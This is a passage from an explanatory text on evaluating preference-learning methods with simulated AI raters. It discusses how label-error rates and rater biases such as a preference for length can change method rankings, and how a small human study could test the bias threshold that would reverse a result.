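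In *ABC-Align*, pooling the two kinds of labels did well when 5% of the AI labels were wrong but fell behind the unbiased correction when 20% were wrong, so the best choice between those two methods depends on the AI rater's error rate. *ABC-Align*'s own method came first at all three rates tested, but the errors were random in every case, and the result may not hold for other kinds of error. RIME, for example, lost its lead on HalfCheetah when the errors were no longer random.

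If the ranking of the methods changes when the simulated raters make different errors, the simulation can't support a general claim that one method is better. If the ranking stays the same, the claim holds for the errors tested, but people may make other kinds.

#### Finding the error that would reverse the result

A more informative report would also give the size of error that would reverse the ranking. Suppose X beats Z in a simulation, where X writes answers like the earlier 100-word one (true reward 2) and Z writes answers like the padded 300-word one (true reward 1.5). If raters add a bonus for every hundred words, Z overtakes X once the bonus exceeds 0.25. Researchers should find the actual threshold by retraining both methods with bonuses of different sizes, because training on biased labels would also change the length of the answers.

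A small human study can then check whether people's preference for length is that strong. If people do give a bonus of 0.25 per hundred words, they should choose a padded version of an answer, 200 words longer but no better, over the original about 62% of the time. If they have no preference for length, about 130 comparisons would have an 80% chance of ruling out a bonus that large. This costs far less than retraining X and Z on human labels.

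A simulated result applies only to the bias the researchers chose. Method X might still lead when raters strongly prefer long answers but not when they mildly prefer confident ones, and several biases that don't change the ranking on their own could reverse it together.
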